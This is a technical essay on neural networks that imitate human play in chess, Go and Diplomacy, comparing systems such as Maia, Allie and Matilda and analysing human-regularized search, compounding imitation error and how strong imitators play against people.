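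Some of those misses must come from faulty learning, because Maia-3 improved by 1.7 points when only its size increased. Others may come from inputs that none of these models receives, such as how the player's last few games went or whether they are tired. The rest occur because players are inconsistent. Tang and colleagues note that the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

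The unexplained part of a player's choices is smallest in the opening. If the figures for the personal copies are losses in bits, the usual unit that makes them plausible, a known player's opening move is about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely moves, compared with five for Maia 1900. After the opening, knowing the player only narrows the choice from about 4.4 equally likely moves to 3.9. Measuring how much of the remaining uncertainty is the player's own inconsistency would require seeing the same player in the same position more than once, which almost never happens after the opening.

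## Whether imitators play as well as the people they copy

Every score so far measures one move at a time, in a position that people reached. In a whole game, a program's own moves help determine the positions it faces, and games soon diverge. If two players of the same rating pick the same move half the time, they will pick the same ten moves in a row about once in 1,000 tries. An imitator can therefore depart from any recorded game within a few moves and still play as people do. A fair comparison uses whole games and measures how often the imitator wins, what rating it earns and how often it makes mistakes.

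Networks that imitate weak players tend to play better than those players, and networks that imitate strong players tend to play worse.

### The Maia bots on Lichess

CSSLab, the University of Toronto group that built Maia, runs three of its networks as bots on Lichess, named maia1, maia5 and maia9. According to the group's code repository, *maia-chess*, an ordinary engine program loads the network and plays its top move for the current position without looking ahead. A network run this way always plays the same move in the same position, so the bots also use opening books, which are prepared collections of first moves.

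The table compares each bot's rapid rating on Lichess in May or June 2024 with the ratings of the players in its training games. The last column uses the Elo formula with the middle of each training range.

| Bot | Players it learned from | Bot's rapid rating | Expected score against those players |
|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1513 | 89% |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1662 | 66% |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1751 | 24% |

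The human players' ratings span 800 points, but the bots' ratings span only 238. The pattern is similar in the other formats. In June 2024, maia1 was rated 1459 in blitz and 1578 in classical, the slowest format, on Lichess, and maia5 was rated 1657 in bullet. The newest Lichess rating for maia9 is 1686 in blitz, from April 2026.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the range it was trained on. That still holds for maia1 and maia5 but not for maia9. Jacob and colleagues had already judged maia9 clearly weaker in 2021 than the players it imitates in every format except bullet, where people have little time to think.

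These ratings are rough evidence. The training games date from 2017 to 2019, and the meaning of a Lichess rating may have changed since. Opponents who find a way to beat a bot that always repeats its moves can also try the same game again, which could lower its rating.

### Go and Diplomacy

The shortfall at the top also appears in Go. Jacob and colleagues report that networks trained only to imitate human play had not got past a mid-expert level on online servers, even though they had learned from games played by top experts and masters.

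In no-press Diplomacy, an imitation policy scored 7.9% in a mixed pool of agents, where an equal share is 14.3%. The other agents were programs, so the score doesn't measure how well the policy would do against the people it copies. Prediction accuracy is also a poor measure of strength. Jacob and colleagues found that adding human-regularized search to their imitation policy made it substantially stronger but left its accuracy at predicting human orders about the same.

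### Allie's trial against human opponents

The largest direct test of strength comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put five programs on Lichess for several weeks. The programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Three of them used no search:

- Maia, using the network nearest the opponent's rating.
- Allie set to the opponent's rating, drawing its moves at random from its predicted probabilities (temperature 1).
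- Allie set to a rating of 2500, always playing its most probable move.

The other two were versions of Allie with a small look-ahead search. One explored 50 lines of play before every move. The other averaged 50 but explored more in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer.

Zhang and colleagues calculated each program's performance rating with the International Chess Federation's method, which uses the program's score to work out how far above or below its opponents' average rating it played. They then sorted the opponents into 200-point rating groups and measured the difference between the program's performance rating and the opponents' average rating in each group. A program that matched its opponents' strength at every level would have a difference of zero in every group.

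| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, random draws | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 lines every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, more lines where people think longer | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

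Maia and the random version of Allie were roughly level with opponents rated up to about 2100, but against players above 2400 they scored only 12.5% and 11.1%, respectively. Setting the network to play like a 2500-rated player therefore isn't enough to make it as strong as one.

The version of Allie with the flexible search came closest to its opponents overall, with an average gap of 49 rating points. That gap is small, equivalent to scoring 57% or 43% instead of 50%, and some of it is luck. If the games were evenly divided among the programs and eight rating groups, each program would have played about 190 games per group, and even a perfectly matched program would show an average gap of around 20 points. Against the weakest players, though, search made Allie too strong. It performed at 1196 against 1100-rated players, while the random version without search performed at 1134.

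The trial is hard to reconcile with the Maia bots' ratings. A program rated 1686 should score less than 1% against 2500-rated opponents, but Maia scored about 12% in the trial against players rated above 2400, where it would have used its 1900 network. Strong players may have taken games against a bot lightly, or the bots' regular opponents may have learned to exploit them. The evidence that imitators play worse than the people they copy is strong for players rated above 2400 but mixed for those rated in the 1900s.

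### Averaging away individual mistakes

Anderson and colleagues explain the strength of the weaker Maias by comparing them to a committee. Playing Maia 1100 is more like facing a group of 1100-rated players who vote on each move than facing any one of them, so a mistake that only a few of them would make never gets played.

The effect depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose that in one kind of position 70% of players find the right move, and the rest make three different mistakes, 10% each. In another kind, 40% find the right move and 60% fall into the same trap. A program can choose among the moves in several ways, depending on its temperature T, which turns each probability p(a) into

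p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, the program gets closer to always playing the most probable move. The table shows how often a program that copied the players' probabilities perfectly would make a mistake.

| Kind of position | Players | Program at T = 1 | Program at T = 0.5 | Always the top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 30% | 30% | 6% | 0% |
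| Shared trap | 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

A program that always plays the move it predicts as most likely avoids mistakes that only a few players make, but it always makes a mistake that most players make. It ends up stronger than the players it copies only if avoiding the first kind helps more than repeating the second kind hurts. At temperature 1, where the program picks each move as often as it predicts people would, a perfect copy makes mistakes exactly as often as the group does, so averaging over many players gives it no advantage.

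Maia repeats some human mistakes and probably avoids others. Anderson and colleagues describe a position where people often play a tempting but wrong pawn move, and the Maia networks predict that move up to a level of around 1500. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In most other cases Maia's top choice is a different move, and many of those moves are probably better.

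Allie's trial fits this account at low ratings. The version that drew its moves at random performed within 34 points of its 1100-rated opponents, while Maia performed about 150 points above them. Against 2500-rated players, Allie's top-move version performed 124 points better than the random version. The two had nearly the same rating setting, so the comparison isolates how they chose moves. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier transformer that played above the level of its training games when its designers lowered the temperature.

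But averaging can only explain why copies are too strong. Allie's top-move version was about 240 points weaker than its 2500-rated opponents, so something else must weaken copies of strong players by more than averaging strengthens them. At some level between weak and strong players, the two effects cancel, and a copy can have the same rating as the players it imitates without making the same mistakes.

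One possible reason is that a small error in the probabilities weakens a copy of a strong player more than a copy of a weak one. The model in the earlier example, which shifts 1% of its probability to senseless moves, blunders about a tenth more often than the players it copies if they blunder on 10% of their moves, but about twice as often if they blunder on 1%.

### Missing calculation

Strong players look ahead before they move. A ladder in Go, for instance, is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it zigzags across the board. Whether the chase succeeds can depend on a single stone at the far side, so players check by following the moves in their heads. An imitation network without search chooses its move after a single pass through its layers.

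This would explain why copies fall further behind stronger players, and why maia9 seemed to keep up only in bullet. The two search versions of Allie provide better evidence, because they used the same amount of computation on average. The version that used more of it on positions where people think longest performed 210 points better against 2500-rated players. Search also made Allie better at predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above.

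Besides supplying calculation, search can stop a program from playing a move that loses a piece at once, so part of the gain may come from removing blunders that the network should not have produced.

Networks can also play better without search than the results for imitators suggest. Zhang and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues both cite work by Ruoss and others, who trained a transformer on a strong engine's evaluations and reached grandmaster strength without search. Monroe and colleagues also cite evidence of learned planning inside a Leela network. The training data may therefore limit imitators more than the lack of search does, because a person's move is a noisier sign of which moves are good than an engine's evaluation is.

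Maia-3 partly supports this, because it predicts human moves better without search than Allie does with search. But better prediction doesn't guarantee stronger play, as the Diplomacy results showed.

A network that plays weakly when copying weak players may still have the knowledge to play better. *Playing Dumb* studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Simple probes detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal numbers with about 96% accuracy, and that accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

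The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns those internal numbers into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters. In the lowest band, the retrained versions found the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4%. A second method, which strengthened internal features linked to the relevant concepts without changing the last layer, raised the figure from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

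A copy of a weak player can make that player's mistakes for a different reason. A beginner may not notice a threat, while Maia-2 at a low setting encodes the threat but gives the best move too little probability. This evidence covers only positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest setting, and only concepts that a program can read directly off the board. It doesn't show whether an imitator has the long calculations of a 2500-rated player somewhere inside it.

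### Errors that build on one another

A third explanation is that an imitator learns from positions that people reached. When it makes a move that people would not, the game enters a position that the records may not cover, where the imitator is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic bound on this effect. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step can cost between 0 and 1, and that the imitator departs from the demonstrator with probability ε in situations the demonstrator reaches. Then

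cost of imitator ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε

The reasoning is short. At each step, the imitator has a chance of at most ε of making its first slip. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at every step that remains. If ε is the same at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is no more than T²ε. With 40 steps and a 1% chance of a slip, this comes to 8.2. If the imitator always recovered at once, the extra cost would be at most 0.4. Doubling the length of the task doubles the second figure but roughly quadruples the first.

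The bound fits chess only loosely. A game has one result, so a slip can lose at most one game, however many moves remain, and the chance of at least one slip grows no faster than the number of moves. The bound also counts every departure from the demonstrator's play as an error, although players of the same rating often choose different moves.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with log-loss, the cross-entropy loss that human-move predictors normally use, can avoid the quadratic growth. The log-losses of a game's moves add up to the log-loss of the whole game, so training on single moves also fits the distribution of whole games. If the total reward has a fixed range, as the result of a chess game does, and the network applies the same learned rule at every step, the guarantee need not get worse as games get longer.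 For demonstrators who choose partly at random, as groups of people do, the guarantee improves more slowly with the number of recorded games.

The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the demonstrators' policy. That fails if the players respond to things the network never receives, such as the clock. It also takes very accurate copying before closeness in single moves ensures closeness in results. By a standard inequality, the copy's expected score against a given opponent differs from the players' by at most

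√(D/2)

where D is the KL divergence over the whole game. To guarantee a difference of no more than 5 percentage points, D must be at most 0.005 nats, or about 0.0001 nats per move over 40 moves. The loss gap between Maia 1900 and Maia-2 is about a thousand times larger than that. A divergence of 0.10 nats per move makes the formula give a number above 1, which rules out nothing.

It is uncertain whether errors build up this way in real games. Compounding error could explain why Allie's opponents complained of late blunders that its accuracy scores don't reflect, because the accuracy test uses positions from human games, while the opponents faced positions that Allie helped to create. But Allie also draws its moves at random and so occasionally plays an improbable one, which could produce the same pattern.

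Compounding error would also explain why strong players are harder to copy. The games of 1100-rated players include many positions that follow a blunder, so an imitator that blunders still faces positions like those it was trained on. Masters rarely lose a piece for nothing, so their games show much less of how they would play afterwards. But strong players would also be harder to copy if the problem were that imitators don't calculate. To test which explanation is right, researchers could take positions that imitators reached in their own play, have people of the right strength continue from them, and check whether the imitators predict those moves as well as moves in ordinary games.

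### Whether people can tell the difference

Zhang and colleagues invited players to fill out a survey after each game. Of those who had played Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed that it was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. 38.6% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. Allie's lead in humanlikeness is small, considering that it also imitates thinking times and resignations, which Maia does not.

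In written comments, opponents described particular similarities to and differences from human play. One, rated 1640, thought Allie resigned exactly when a person would and seemed to lose heart as its position got worse. Another, rated 1940, found its moves close to human but sometimes without a clear plan. A third, rated 2004, noticed that the search version was willing to trade pieces when it was a piece behind. People who are behind usually avoid trades, because a complicated position gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. This player added that nothing would have seemed suspicious in a normal game.

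All of these players knew they were facing a program, which may have led them to look for signs of one. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future blind test in which players don't know whether their opponent is a program or a person of similar rating. The Maia Chess website has a "bot-or-not" challenge, described there as a Turing test. Results from such tests would be most useful if they included how often players mistake a real person for a bot. If players call 30% of programs and 25% of people bots, the copy is nearly convincing, but the 30% alone would not show this.

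Software might easily detect even a copy that fooled every opponent. People judge an opponent on one game of perhaps 40 moves, and they have only a vague idea of how likely each move was. The programs that identify individual Lichess players from their moves do far better with 100 games than with ten, and a detector for imitators could also pool a bot's games.

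## Search held close to a human policy in chess and Go

Programs that imitate strong players lose to the players they copy, and look-ahead search makes up much of the difference. But a search aimed only at winning soon chooses moves that people wouldn't play. Jacob and colleagues used a search that looks for better results but is penalized for departing from a network trained on human games. A small search of this kind made Maia and a Go network much stronger and slightly better at predicting human moves.

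### The anchor and the penalty

The anchor policy, written τ, is the fixed imitation policy that the program pays for leaving. Suppose a program knows Q(a), the expected result after each move a in some position, on a scale where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It then picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

The sum is the program's average result. The KL divergence measures how far its policy lies from the anchor, and λ sets the price of that distance. Exactly one policy reaches the maximum:

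π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ) over all legal moves b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, rearrange the formula to Q(a) = λ log(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ log Z and substitute it into the objective. The terms containing τ cancel, which leaves

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π\*.

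The solution multiplies each move's human probability by a factor that grows with the move's value, then rescales. λ has the same units as the results. If one move is better than another by exactly λ, the odds between them shift by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Take a position with three moves:

| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Average result | KL from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result Q | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | | |
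| Anchor τ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0 |
| Program, λ = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.134 | 0.06 |
| Program, λ = 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.200 | 2.25 |

At λ = 0.1 the program still plays A most often, as people do, but it plays the better moves a little more often than they do. At λ = 0.01 it plays C 99% of the time, although only one person in ten would, and its divergence from the anchor is about 35 times larger than at λ = 0.1.

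### Tree search as a penalized search

Chess and Go programs have to estimate Q, usually with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. Each line, called a playout, has three steps.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through positions it has already explored. At each one, it picks the move with the highest value of

   Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

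   where N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, n(a) is how many of them chose move a, Q(a) is their average result, and c is a constant.
2. When it reaches a position it has not explored, a value network estimates who will win.
3. It adds this estimate to the averages of all the moves along the way.

The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move to which the network τ assigns a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move. After the last playout, the program plays each move with a probability equal to its share of the playouts.

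The designers of AlphaZero arrived at this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a penalized problem much like the one above. Let A be the number of legal moves, and let y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N) be a move's share of the playouts, with one extra playout counted for every move. The rule then becomes: pick the move with the highest

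Q(a) + λ τ(a) / y(a), where λ = c √N / (A + N)

This expression is also the rate at which the quantity

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ ‖ y)

rises when y(a) grows. Each playout therefore goes to the move where one more playout would raise the quantity fastest, and the shares drift toward the policy that maximizes it. At the maximum, the rate is the same for every move. If that common rate is α, the solution is

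π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1. With few playouts the agreement is rough. For a fixed target, 30 legal moves and 50 playouts, Grill and colleagues' bound allows the search's probability for a move to be off by as much as 36 percentage points.

The KL divergence here has its two policies in the opposite order, so it penalizes the program mainly for neglecting moves the anchor often plays, rather than for playing moves the anchor almost never plays. The table compares the exact solutions at λ = 0.1. The first three rows are the moves in the earlier example. The last two are moves from separate positions, where all the other moves are equally good.

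| Move | Anchor | Penalty KL(π ‖ τ) | Penalty KL(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 43% |
| B | 30% | 34% | 31% |
| C | 10% | 21% | 26% |
| A blunder that costs 0.5 | 10% | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| A rare move that gains 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 80% |

The order hardly matters for moves of similar value, but it matters a great deal for blunders. Tree search's form of the penalty preserves blunders much better, though the search still makes them far less often than people do. A search at this setting would copy beginners poorly under either form of the penalty.

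In the last row, a program that is supposed to stay close to people would usually play a move that one person in 10,000 chooses. A small search rarely finds such a move, because it has to try a move before it can detect that the move is good. If untried moves are valued about the same as the others, as in Jacob and colleagues' version, the search first tries a move with anchor probability τ(a) after roughly 1/τ(a) playouts. With 50 playouts, it mostly tries moves with a network probability of at least 2%.

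λ also depends on the number of playouts, N, and falls roughly as c/√N in a large search. With c at 2, λ is about 0.3 after 50 playouts and 0.03 after 5,000. Searching longer therefore reduces the influence of the human policy unless the designer also raises c. Allie's flexible search explores more lines in positions where it predicts people will think longer. In those positions, it both looks further ahead and gives the search results more weight relative to the human policy.

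(As printed in Jacob and colleagues, the objective has a plus sign before the KL term, and λ grows in proportion to √N. Both appear to be slips. A plus sign would reward the program for leaving the anchor, and an appendix to the same paper uses a λ that shrinks as the search grows.)

### What 50 playouts do to an imitator

Jacob and colleagues ran this search on three Maia networks and on their own network for professional Go, with 50 playouts per move. The networks supplied both the anchor and the estimates of who would win, so the search used no knowledge from a strong engine. Only c varied. The table gives the share of human moves matched, the average loss, and the score in 1,000 games against the same network without search. The values of λ follow from c and the number of playouts.

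| | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate λ | – | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **Moves matched** | | | | | | |
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
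| **Loss (nats)** | | | | | | |
| Maia 1500 | 1.476 | 1.469 | 1.465 | 1.470 | 1.504 | 1.598 |
| Maia 1900 | 1.440 | 1.429 | 1.422 | 1.418 | 1.443 | 1.529 |
| Go network | 1.388 | 1.362 | 1.359 | 1.362 | 1.391 | 1.478 |
| **Score against no search** | | | | | | |
| Maia 1900 | – | 72.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| Go network | – | 73.2% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |

Search that stays close to the human policy improves the predictions of every network, and search that strays far from it makes them worse. The improvement grows with player strength, from 0.2 points at 1100 to 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. The best setting also allows more deviation for stronger players, going from c = 5 for the two weaker groups to c = 2 for the 1900 group and the Go professionals. Even c = 2 keeps the search close to the human policy. A λ of 0.3 is worth 15 percentage points of expected score, so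 the search departs from the network's choice only when the difference in expected score is large.

The loss improves slightly, by 0.7% for Maia 1500, 1.5% for Maia 1900 and 2.1% in Go. A search with 50 playouts often gives some moves none, so a policy based on playout counts has infinite loss if a person plays one of those moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore put the search's estimates of Q into the exact penalized solution and scored the resulting policy. This policy is not quite the same as the one that won the games, which drew its moves from the playout counts and could never play some moves that people do play.

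At c = 1, search still helps Maia 1900 and the Go network match more human moves, but it does not improve their losses. A loose search can therefore improve a program's guess at the most likely move without improving the rest of its probabilities.

The gains in strength are much larger than the gains in prediction. A score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. Some of that lead might come from the opponent, the network without search, which drew its moves at random from its probabilities and so sometimes played very unlikely ones. Jacob and colleagues repeated the games with both sides at a temperature of 0.3, which makes unlikely moves much rarer. The searching side's score fell from 72.2% to 62.4% at c = 10, but only from 88.0% to 86.1% at c = 2. So search held close to the human policy (c = 10) mainly protects against random mistakes, while looser search (c = 2) also finds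 better moves.

Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people. They argue that search would help Maia 1900 reach the level of the players it imitates. Search might also take it past that level. The maia9 bot had a rapid rating of about 1750 in 2024, and another 350 points would put it near 2100. However, a program's lead over its own network may shrink against other opponents, and the penalty does not steer the program toward a particular rating.

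### Why search first seemed to hurt

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even ten playouts lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, which seems to contradict these results. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier Maia experiments' use of a standard engine's search settings. Engine developers choose those settings to win games, and have no reason to keep the program close to its network's first guess.

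The table supports this explanation only in part. Loosening the hold turns a gain into a loss, soonest for weak players, but the largest drop in the table is 3.7 points. Other engine settings probably contributed to the larger drop. One may be the value the search assigns to untried moves. Some programs treat an untried move as a loss and others as roughly equal to the moves already explored, and Jacob and colleagues warn that this choice can change the behavior of even a large search.

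Programs that are not held close to a human policy match human moves much less often. Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks trained by self-play, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, on the same professional Go games. The networks matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the moves, compared with 57.8% for the imitation network.

### Does search supply the planning that imitators lack?

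If strong players are hard to copy because imitation models don't calculate, search should improve predictions by adding the missing calculation, most of all for strong players. The results for Maia fit this, since the gain from search rose with both the players' rating and their thinking time. For 1900-rated players, it was 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. For 1500-rated players, the gains were 0.2 and 0.7 points. Search also helped each Maia network most when the network was predicting players stronger than those it learned from, which suggests that improvement changes people's play in much the same way that a little search changes a network's.

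The same results would appear if the Maia networks were too weak. They are small and may miss threats that a better network would detect without search. Search would then be making up for poor learning, and the gain from search should shrink as the networks improve.

Zhang and colleagues report that search raised Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 55.9%, and helped only for players rated 2300 and above. With Maia, search had added more than a point at a rating of 1900. Monroe and colleagues then reached 57.1% with Maia-3, which uses no search, so improving the network raised accuracy more than adding search to a weaker one had.

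Allie's result is a slightly unfair test of search, however. Zhang and colleagues took their search settings from AlphaZero and do not report tuning them to match human moves, whereas Jacob and colleagues did tune theirs with Maia. Keeping the search closer to Allie's own policy might have produced a larger gain.

Search had only a small effect on move-matching accuracy, but it added roughly 390 points to Allie's performance against 2500-rated players. This can happen because a few moves decide most games. If a program plays 40 moves and search replaces only one, which would have lost a piece, the change affects 2.5% of the moves and possibly the whole result. Move-matching accuracy gives that move the same weight as a routine recapture.

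### Letting a program learn when to trust an engine

The remaining question is whether search still helps a network as good as Maia-3. Matilda, a 2026 system by Jason Carlson, adds an engine's search to Maia-3 in three steps, without letting the engine choose the move.

1. The 23-million-parameter Maia-3, with its weights frozen, picks its 16 most probable moves. The move the human played is among them 99.9% of the time for players rated 2500 to 2800 and 99.7% of the time above 3000.
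2. Stockfish evaluates those 16 moves and no others, looking about 14 plies ahead.
3. A small transformer with 1.7 million parameters compares the candidates. For each one it receives Maia-3's estimate, Stockfish's evaluation, and how much worse the move is than Stockfish's favorite. It also receives a summary of the position, the time control and, optionally, a vector for the player. It outputs a correction to the logarithm of each candidate's probability.

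The corrections start at zero, so before training the system gives exactly the same probabilities as Maia-3. Training on human moves then teaches it when to give different probabilities.

This is closely related to the penalized objective. Taking the logarithm of the solution for π\* gives

log π\*(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ − log Z

so human-regularized search also adds a correction to the logarithm of the human probability. That correction is always the move's value divided by one fixed number. Matilda learns its corrections from what people did, so it can rely heavily on the engine in some positions and ignore it in others. It also avoids a weakness of Allie's search, which has to rely on the same human-trained network both to suggest moves and to judge them.

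The table shows how much Matilda reduced Maia-3's loss on blitz moves from games outside its training data. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment on blitz and rapid moves. Carlson trained the same system on the same data with and without engine evaluations, and measured how much the evaluations reduced the loss.

| Player's rating | Full system, compared with Maia-3 | Effect of Stockfish's evaluations | Effect of Leela's evaluations |
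|---|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% | – | – |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, a larger gain than any increase in network size has produced. The two engines work very differently, so their similar results suggest that the benefit comes from strong evaluations in general. Without these evaluations, the smaller system improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%.

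*Matilda* takes the jump at 2800 as the point where calculation begins to set players apart, but the experiment's design undermines this. Carlson ran Stockfish on all moves by players rated 2800 or above, and ran it on lower-rated players' moves only in rapid games. The system therefore had no engine evaluations for blitz players at 2700, and the near-zero blitz figure doesn't show whether players below 2800 calculate. In rapid games, where it had evaluations, the improvement at 2700 to 2800 was 6.8%, though part of that may arise because Maia-3 was trained only on blitz. The steady rise from 2800 upward is better evidence about calculation, because Stockfish evaluated all of those moves.

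It is also unclear how much of the full system's 18.5% comes from the engine. The smaller system reached about 10% at ratings above 3000, nearly all of it from the evaluations. But the full system learned from far more games by players rated above 3000, and *Matilda* includes no version of it trained without the engine.

### Calculation or agreement with the engine

If the engine evaluations stand in for human calculation, they should help most where Maia-3's favorite move fails for a concrete reason that the player noticed. *Matilda* divided about 49,000 moves by players rated 2800 or above according to whether the player chose Stockfish's favorite and whether Maia-3's favorite was a mistake, meaning at least a pawn worse than Stockfish's best candidate.

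| Player's move | Maia-3's favorite | Number of moves | Change in loss from engine evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's favorite | A mistake | 886 | 41.3% lower |
| Stockfish's favorite | Sound | 23,317 | 21.4% lower |
| Another move | A mistake | 1,673 | 3.8% higher |
| Another move | Sound | 23,456 | 4.2% higher |

The 41% is less impressive than it looks, because any system that shifts probability toward Stockfish's favorite will do better on moves where the player chose that favorite and worse on the rest. The better measure is the overall loss, which was 3.4% lower. About a third of that net gain comes from the 5% of positions where Maia-3's favorite was a mistake, so the engine does help where calculation should matter most. The rest comes from positions where Maia-3's favorite was sound, including those where it was also Stockfish's first choice and the evaluations could only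 make the system more confident in the same move.

The effect of time pressure is harder to explain. If search stands in for thinking, it should help less when players have little time to think, as it did in Jacob and colleagues' comparison of time controls. But Matilda improved on Maia-3 more under time pressure, by 4.1% on moves made with under ten seconds left, compared with 2.6% on moves made with over a minute left. The larger gain may reflect Maia-3's training rather than how people play. Monroe and colleagues left out moves made in time trouble, so Maia-3 had the most room to improve on them.

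Some players may also have had an engine's help, which would make engine evaluations good predictors for the wrong reason. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules, but any engine users whom Lichess never flagged would remain. Three well-known grandmasters in the test set offer a rough check. Matilda reduced the loss by 6.2% on 373 moves by Magnus Carlsen, whose rating in these games averaged 3121, and by 5.5% for Alireza Firouzja and 4.4% for Daniil Dubov, both rated just above 2900. The average reductions for their rating groups, with blitz and rapid combined, were 22% above 3000 and 12% from 2900 to 3000. Three players are too few to show that undetected engine use raised the averages, and 91% of the 105 players above 3000 did become easier to predict. Still, the largest figures should be treated with caution.

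### The same test in Go

Go allows a cleaner check because superhuman programs did not exist when professionals played their pre-2016 games. Carlson rebuilt the system for Go, using KataGo's human-imitation network as the frozen starting point and a small KataGo search to provide evaluations. He again trained each version with and without the search results.

| Players | Effect of search on the loss | 95% interval |
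|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5 to 6 dan | 0.1% higher | 0.3% higher to no change |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | No change | 0.1% higher to 0.2% lower |
| Professionals, 2014–2015 | 1.8% lower | 1.2% to 2.5% lower |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.2% lower | 1.6% to 2.9% lower |

The benefit for professionals was about the same before and after superhuman programs changed how they study, so the search mostly adds something professionals were already doing themselves. The benefit also agrees well with the 2.1% lower loss that Jacob and colleagues got from 50 playouts on professional games from 2015 and 2016, using a different network and method.

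The result for amateurs is much weaker evidence. Their positions got a single search of 100 playouts spread over 24 candidate moves, which left almost two thirds of the candidates without an evaluation. For the professionals, the search examined each of 16 candidates separately with 150 playouts. *Matilda* acknowledges that the amateur and professional results are therefore not directly comparable, and that a small benefit confined to a few sharp positions could have gone unnoticed. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so the intervals account for the choice of test games but not for variation between training runs.

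## Human-anchored play in Diplomacy

Unlike a chess or Go program, a Diplomacy program needs information about how people play in order to beat them, because it depends on support from other players, whose habits can't be worked out from the rules. A good model of human play therefore helps it win as well as imitate people. The programs that scored best against people used such a model mainly to predict the other six players, and followed it much less strictly when choosing their own orders.

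### Why self-play fails with people

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a policy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Diplomacy scores also add up to a fixed total, but seven players share it, so two of them can gain together at the expense of the rest. This works only if each correctly guesses what the other will do.

Suppose two neighbors can capture a supply center by attacking together from the north or from the south, and the attack fails unless both choose the same side. Two copies of a program that train together will settle on one side, depending on luck in their early games. If people attack from the north 90% of the time and the program has settled on the south, it will coordinate with people one time in ten. More training with its copies won't help, because it already coordinates with them every time.

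DORA, an agent from Meta AI, starts with random networks and learns only from games against itself. On each turn, one network proposes plausible actions for all seven players, and another estimates how well each player will do from the positions that could result. A search uses these estimates to look for an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain much by changing only their own. Both networks then train on the search results.

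Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA is superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but plays the seven-player game poorly with anyone other than its own copies. They also report that two such agents, trained separately and equally well, can each play very poorly in a group made up of copies of the other. DORA's difficulty therefore extends beyond playing with people. Each training run can produce its own conventions, and nothing in DORA's training favors the human ones over any others.

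### piKL-hedge, step by step

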